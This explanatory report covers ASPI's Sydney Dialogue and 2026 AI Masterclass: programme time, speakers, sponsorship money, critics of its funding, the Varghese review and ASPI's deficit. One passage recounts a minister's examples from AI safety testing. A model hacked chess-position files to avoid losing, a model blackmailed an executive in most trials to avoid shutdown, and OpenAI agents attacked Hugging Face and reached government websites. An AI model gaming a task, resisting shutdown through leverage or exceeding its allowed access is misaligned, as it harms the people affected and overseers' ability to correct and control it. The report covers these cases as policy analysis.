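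Officials at the inquiry that week also wanted different things from sovereignty. Bradshaw said her directorate relied entirely on a digital connection with the United States for access to the best models, so she wanted American companies to host models in Australia. Chris Crozier, the Defence Department's chief AI officer, wanted the computing, applications, data and decision-making all in Australia, because he could not depend on an offshore system that "someone can have a bad day and turn off". Hosting would satisfy Bradshaw more easily than Crozier. A frontier model trained in Sydney by an American company would still belong to that company.

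#### How ASPI divided the day

Leaving out breaks and opening and closing remarks, the timetable has 455 minutes of discussion. The table sorts each session by its main subject.

| Main subject | Sessions | Minutes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between states, and defence | Panels on the global state of play, China, and defence | 150 | 33% |
| Australian industry and sovereign AI | Interviews with Charlton and Ayres; panel on a sovereign industry | 110 | 24% |
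| AI companies | Interviews with Ann O'Leary of OpenAI and Jeff Bleich of Anthropic | 60 | 13% |
| AI safety and security | One panel | 55 | 12% |
| Adoption in the Indo-Pacific | One panel | 50 | 11% |
| Cyber security | Interview with Bradshaw | 30 | 7% |

Competition, defence and industry took up well over half the day. No session was only about misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend) or loss of control. Both came up in the safety panel, the longest session, but ASPI also assigned that panel cyber and other security risks, the balance between attack and defence, and Australia's influence on global governance. If the panel had divided its time equally among its subjects, misalignment and loss of control would have had about 14 minutes, or 3 per cent of the day. The interviews with Ayres, O'Leary and Bleich each covered safety among several topics. Adding an equal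 share of those interviews brings the total to about 31 minutes, or 7 per cent.

These rough estimates describe a plan, and the actual discussion may have differed, especially so soon after Amodei's appeal. ASPI's description of the safety panel did mention Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos Preview model publicly because it was too good at hacking, and the "astounding tale" of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Both examples concern hacking, though, and ASPI mostly treated loss of control as a threat to networks. That focus suits a security institute, but it leaves less room for the question Leahy raised in 2024 of whether anyone knows how to give a very capable system the right goals.

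ASPI also set the defence panel practical topics: faster targeting and decisions, back-office work, and lessons from Ukraine's use of drones and AI. Nelli Blinova, of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, was due to speak. The panel on adoption started from Australia's aim of becoming the Pacific's preferred partner in building AI capacity, with Australia's cyber ambassador, Jessica Hunter, as moderator. Even the opening panel on the global state of play was to discuss working with India under PACTS, the agreement the two governments had unveiled in July. In several sessions, ASPI started from existing Australian policy and asked how to carry it out.

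#### Who spoke, and for whom

O'Leary and Bleich were each interviewed for half an hour, as long as either minister, and their combined time was longer than the safety panel. Schmidt had left Google well before he spoke at the Dialogue, but O'Leary and Bleich represented companies with current business before the Australian Government. Officials told the inquiry that copyright law was the frontier companies' main concern about training models in Australia, and the government was consulting on whether to change it. The topics for both interviews included the company's plans in Australia, data centres, risk and safety. No report of either interview has appeared, so it is unknown how hard the interviewers pressed them. If they had been on the safety panel, other experts could also have questioned them.

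The other speakers were more varied. ASPI's *Speakers*, a list from before the event, includes Andrew Hastie, the opposition's spokesman on industry; Kate Conroy, who runs the government's AI Safety Institute; an executive of Amazon Web Services; and Papua New Guinea's top technology official. Elsewhere, ASPI advertised senior officials from Fiji and India, so this time it did give some room to governments it thinks the world hears too little from. The list includes a legal scholar from Taiwan but nobody from mainland China, despite the 50 minutes set aside for Chinese AI. This doesn't prove that nobody from mainland China spoke, since the list also omits O'Leary and Bleich.

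#### Two other Australian meetings

The Australian AI Safety Forum, held at the University of Sydney on 7 and 8 July 2026, gave much more attention to misalignment. Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2026* (2026) describes talks, workshops and structured discussion based on the science of AI safety, with sponsorship from the federal industry department.

Charlton also spoke there, with quite different priorities. In *AI Safety Forum*, he said the defining question of AI safety is whether "humans remain in control of what AI does", and he put misalignment above every other frontier risk. He gave the example of a model that was losing to a chess engine and hacked the files recording the pieces' positions. In another test, a model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it chose blackmail in 96 per cent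 of trials. He also described the AI Safety Institute's work with the Gradient Institute on what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, and with the national science agency, CSIRO, on how people can oversee very capable systems.

He told the Forum that the time to deal with such behaviour was while it was "still confined to the testing lab". The month before, OpenAI's models had already reached Australian government websites from inside a training and testing programme. The Forum's subject was therefore more urgent than its audience could have known, and closer to Bradshaw's concern with early warning than the two events' programmes suggest.

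The United States Studies Centre, a research centre at the University of Sydney, held a smaller meeting in Canberra in May, with the foreign affairs and industry departments as partners. It was a "Track 1.5" dialogue, in which officials talk informally with outside experts. The Masterclass was more public and had a wider agenda, and its advertised programme included an intelligence chief, ministers and two frontier AI companies. The centre's *Shaping the future of AI* (2026) sets out the main themes and policy ideas from the May dialogue, but ASPI does not appear to have published anything similar about the Masterclass.

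## Who pays for it, and does the money matter?

Most of the Dialogue's known funding comes from the Australian Government, and technology companies provide nearly all the rest. Critics have said since the first summit that ASPI's funders get influence in return. ASPI's accounts can't settle whether that is true, but they show that the event relies heavily on two government departments and that ASPI has little in reserve.

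### The 2025 sponsors

ASPI sells sponsorship in tiers. ASPI's *Partnerships & Sponsors* lists ten sponsors for the 2025 summit, not counting the media partner and a firm that helps ASPI develop its websites:

- **Platinum:** the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade
- **Gold:** the Department of Home Affairs
- **Silver:** Google, and Japan Nexus Intelligence, a company that tracks disinformation
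- **Bronze:** the Department of Industry, Science and Resources; Microsoft; Cisco; BAE Systems Digital Intelligence, part of the British arms company; and Fivecast and Brighten Tech, which collect online data for security work

ASPI tells sponsors that they will be "at the centre of progress on real world problems" and that sponsorship will help them build their brand and explain the benefits of their technology to governments and other companies. The pitch doesn't mention speaking slots or seats in the closed sessions, so if sponsors get either, they must arrange it privately. The audience alone may be worth the price, because BAE, Fivecast and Brighten Tech all market their services to security agencies, and officials from such agencies attend.

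### Meta's role, and the other sponsors

Foreign Brief's *Inaugural Sydney Dialogue summit to begin*, a short news item from November 2021, described the first summit as "cohosted by the Australian government and Meta", Facebook's owner. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the item doesn't mention ASPI, which convened the summit. Michael McKinley, a retired Australian academic who taught strategy, wrote in Pearls and Irritations' *The inaugural ASPI Sydney Dialogue is a national embarrassment* that ASPI's promotional material called the foreign affairs department a "premier sponsor" and Meta a "gold sponsor". Foreign Brief probably mistook the two main sponsors for the hosts.

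Meta was still prominent at the summit. Nick Clegg, then its vice president for global affairs, took part, and ASPI's *TSD Archive* lists an article by him on rival visions of the internet. The company had also funded ASPI before the Dialogue existed. ASPI (2021) lists A$100,000 from Facebook in 2019–20 for the institute's cyber policy centre. The journalist Michelle Fahy (2021), in *How the military-industrial complex has captured Australia’s top strategic advisory body*, put Facebook's payments in 2020–21 at A$269,574, the most from any technology company that year.

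The accounts are the best guide to who sponsored the event in 2023 and 2024. They show payments from the Foreign Affairs and Home Affairs departments, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft. ASPI also listed AWS as a sponsor of the 2026 Masterclass.

### What the accounts show

Australian financial years run from July to June. The table lists every payment marked for the Dialogue in the 2023–24 funding figures from ASPI (2025) and in ASPI's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025). The brackets show which summit each payment was for.

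| Payer | Received in 2023–24 (A$) | Received in 2024–25 (A$) |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade | 627,000 ("2023–2024") | 400,000 (2025) |
| Department of Home Affairs | 100,000 (2024) | 200,000 (2025) |
| Amazon Web Services | 50,000 (2023) | 75,000 (2024) |
| Microsoft | 50,000 (2024) | none |
| Japan Nexus Intelligence | none | 100,000 (2025) |
| Cisco | none | 50,000 (2025) |
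| **Total** | **827,000** | **825,000** |
| **Government share** | **88%** | **73%** |

In 2024–25, ASPI received A$750,000 for the 2025 summit, about 5 per cent of its total revenue of A$14.3 million. The two departments provided 80 per cent of the summit money.

But A$750,000 was not the summit's budget. ASPI records sponsorship as income when the money arrives, and the financial year ended five months before the summit. By then, Google, Microsoft, BAE and the other remaining sponsors had paid nothing marked for the 2025 event, so any later payments belong in the 2025–26 accounts. The figure also excludes ticket sales, which ASPI reports as a single total for all its events (A$488,201 in 2024–25). The summit's costs aren't listed in the accounts either, so it's impossible to tell whether the Dialogue makes or loses money.

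The four payments suggest that each tier has a set price, which doubles from one tier to the next. Cisco paid A$50,000 for bronze, Japan Nexus Intelligence A$100,000 for silver, Home Affairs A$200,000 for gold and Foreign Affairs A$400,000 for platinum. If all ten sponsors paid these rates, the 2025 summit raised A$1.1 million in sponsorship, 59 per cent of it from government departments. This is a rough estimate, since some sponsors may have negotiated discounts or paid in kind.

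It's harder to tell whether Foreign Affairs has raised or cut its funding. ASPI describes the A$627,000, which includes travel costs, as a contribution to the Dialogue "2023–2024", which could mean two summits or one financial year. If it covered two summits, the department paid about A$314,000 for each and then raised its contribution for 2025. If it covered only the 2024 summit, the department later cut its contribution by more than a third.

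Some sponsors also pay ASPI for things other than the Dialogue, so their sponsorship alone is not enough to judge their influence. Microsoft gave A$50,000 for the 2024 summit, but it paid ASPI about A$421,000 in 2023–24, mostly for a corporate partnership. Home Affairs paid A$400,000 in 2024–25 for two years of corporate partnership, twice what it paid for the Dialogue.

### The case against ASPI's funding

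Fahy's criticism is about ASPI as a whole. She reported that ASPI's income beyond its base funding grew from less than A$500,000 in 2011–12 to A$6.7 million in 2020–21. The US Government gave A$1.58 million in 2020–21, the largest amount after the Department of Defence's core grant. Technology companies gave about A$737,000 that year and arms companies about A$317,000. She argued that all these funders get "influence" in return, and that ASPI should once again be truly independent and publish a range of views.

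Fahy acknowledged that the arms industry's payments might not look large, but thought the industry had more influence through people in senior positions. Such ties still existed in June 2025, when Kathryn Toohey, a retired major general on ASPI's council, was also a director of the shipbuilder Austal. But arms companies matter less to the Dialogue than to ASPI's annual defence conference, for which Thales alone paid A$150,000 in 2024–25. BAE's digital business was the only arms-company sponsor of the 2025 Dialogue.

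McKinley criticised the Dialogue itself. He objected to giving Modi a platform because of his government's treatment of minorities and dissent, and he asked why ASPI and Foreign Affairs would associate with Meta at all. Frances Haugen, a former employee, had recently released internal Facebook documents, and McKinley thought the company deserved criminal prosecution. His article is a polemic that calls ASPI a "consigliere", but it raises a different problem from Fahy's. A sponsor can benefit from appearing beside prime ministers even if it never influences a session. ASPI now offers sponsors much the same benefit, saying it will help them build their brand as "a positive contributor to a global conversation".

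### ASPI's reply

ASPI told Fahy that it had "complete editorial independence" over what it researched and would refuse money from anyone who tried to limit that. Its general defence is that it has many funders and names them. It lists its funding sources in its annual report, acknowledges funders in individual publications, and reports under Australia's foreign influence scheme where appropriate. ASPI told the Senate committee that it was one of the only think tanks to publish an annual report disclosing all its funding.

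The disclosure is valuable because outsiders couldn't otherwise check who had paid for the Dialogue, and few conferences publish anything comparable. It lets readers look for bias but doesn't prevent it. ASPI also says that peer review protects the quality of its funded work. Reviewers can catch a slanted argument in a report, but they probably couldn't check a decision about whom to invite on stage.

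ASPI has many funders, so a company that threatened to withdraw its sponsorship would have little leverage. No company provided much more than 1 per cent of ASPI's revenue in 2024–25. A minister could have a lot of leverage, because the federal government provided 66 per cent, counting both its grants for ASPI's Canberra and Washington offices and payments from individual departments.

The people who run ASPI also have close ties to government. Justin Bassi, who took over at ASPI in May 2022, was chief of staff to Foreign Minister Marise Payne from June 2019 to March 2022. He held that job when she announced the Dialogue and when her department sponsored the first one. There's nothing improper about that career, and it leaves him well placed to attract ministers, but it makes the Dialogue look less like an outsider's challenge to official thinking.

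### Do sponsors get to speak?

Sponsors and speakers overlap. ASPI's combined list of speakers from 2021 and 2023 includes Clegg, Simon Milner of Meta (listed once for each summit) and a chief technologist from AWS, which helped pay for the 2023 event. An AWS executive was also on the speaker list for the 2026 Masterclass.

The overlap is greatest for the two departments. Payne and Karen Andrews, the Home Affairs Minister, both spoke in 2021. The 2023 speakers included Andrews's successor, Clare O'Neil, and the head of her department, Michael Pezzullo. ASPI (2024) listed Tim Watts, the Assistant Foreign Minister, first among the speakers it announced for that year's summit. Home Affairs paid A$100,000 towards the same summit, and ASPI's announcement of it quoted O'Neil praising the "constructive debate" that the Dialogue fosters.

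None of this proves that sponsors buy speaking slots. The organisers of a technology policy summit would want the Foreign Minister and large technology companies whether or not they paid. Some companies spoke without appearing in either year's accounts, including the arms company Anduril and the drone maker Skydio in 2023, although any payments for that April's summit could have arrived before July and so fallen outside these accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear in the accounts either, and both were on the 2026 Masterclass programme. Any sponsorship they gave that event would appear only in later accounts.

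Meta's sponsorship did not keep its critics out. In 2021 the speakers included Maria Ressa, who has long accused Facebook of helping to spread disinformation, and Zeynep Tufekci, an academic who has written critically about social media. ASPI's archive lists Clegg's article alongside "No Accountability Without Liability" by Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. This is good evidence against the claim that Meta could control the programme, but it doesn't rule out subtler influence over which companies get a sympathetic interviewer or which topics organisers leave out.

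Japan Nexus Intelligence, which works on disinformation, paid more than any other company in the accounts for the 2025 summit, and disinformation was on that year's programme. The company more likely chose an event that already suited its business than influenced the programme, because disinformation had also been a theme in 2024 and the company doesn't appear in ASPI's accounts for 2023–24.

A sponsorship contract that promised a speaking slot would be better evidence of sponsor influence, as would a speaker whom ASPI dropped after a sponsor complained, but neither has come to light. With the government, the more likely risk is that organisers avoid embarrassing a department they will soon ask for money. ASPI did invite the opposition's Andrew Hastie to the Masterclass, so it doesn't exclude the government's opponents, but inviting them is easier than planning a session on a sponsor's failures.

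### The Varghese review

The government has since changed how it funds think tanks like ASPI. Peter Varghese, a former head of the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, reviewed federal funding for strategic policy work and submitted his report in July 2024. The government published the report and its response on 19 December. According to ASPI, the review recognised both the institute's "groundbreaking analysis", including on controversial subjects such as China and human rights, and the importance of think tanks being independent of government.

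The review recommended several changes that affect ASPI:

- Federal funding for its Washington office would end in June 2025.
- From 2027, think tanks would compete for operating grants, which would run for five years.
- The Department of Defence would have an observer on ASPI's council.
- The council would have more say over its own membership, in consultation with the Minister for Defence.
- ASPI would get help in becoming eligible for tax-deductible donations.

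The government accepted the first and agreed in principle to extend ASPI's Defence grant, worth A$4 million a year, until 30 June 2027. It agreed fully to eight of the review's 14 recommendations, agreed in principle to three and noted three, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *2026–27 government priorities for strategic policy research*. The department says the government has now carried out most of its response.

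Competing for grants could make ASPI more independent, because its core funding would no longer be a standing arrangement with one department. But the government has begun publishing annual priorities for the research it funds, based on its national security policy, and a think tank that needs to win grants has a reason to propose work on those priorities. An observer from Defence would also bring ASPI closer to its largest funder, even though the council would gain more control over its membership.

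### ASPI's deficit and the next Dialogue

ASPI ran a deficit of A$1.7 million in 2024–25. It said uncertainty over the review had delayed and reduced sponsorship in the first half of the year. It also blamed the Trump administration's freeze on foreign aid, which cut its funding from the US State Department, and a Defence grant that had stayed at the same level since 2018 while costs rose.

Sponsors may well have hesitated in 2024, but sponsorship was probably not the main problem. ASPI's total sponsorship income, which covers far more than the Dialogue, rose by about a fifth over the full year, from A$4.1 million to A$5 million. Contract revenue fell by a third, or about A$1.1 million, and spending rose by A$1.2 million.

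The 2023–24 deficit was larger, at A$2.6 million, but A$2.5 million of that was spending on ASPI's Washington office from money received in an earlier year. In 2024–25 ASPI received another A$2.5 million for Washington and still lost A$1.7 million. Its net assets fell from A$5.4 million in June 2023 to A$1.1 million two years later, so another A$1.7 million deficit would leave it owing more than it owned. Donations are unlikely to help soon, since they came to A$1,050 in 2024–25 and ASPI was still waiting for approval of its tax status in October 2025.

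Foreign Affairs and Home Affairs fund the Dialogue separately, so the end of the Defence grant would not directly end it. But ASPI needs core funding to keep the staff who organise its events. Without that funding, it would have to cover more of the summit's costs by selling more tickets or finding more corporate sponsors, and AI companies would be obvious candidates. That would make the event less dependent on government but strengthen McKinley's objection.

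The 2026 Masterclass was presumably cheaper than a full summit, since most of ASPI's staff work in Canberra. That may explain its format, but this is only a guess. Citing the end of the Defence grant, ASPI sought a short extension of its Canberra lease rather than a five-year one. A full summit also needs commitments many months ahead, and ASPI may find those hard to make for any date after June 2027 until it knows whether it has won a new grant.
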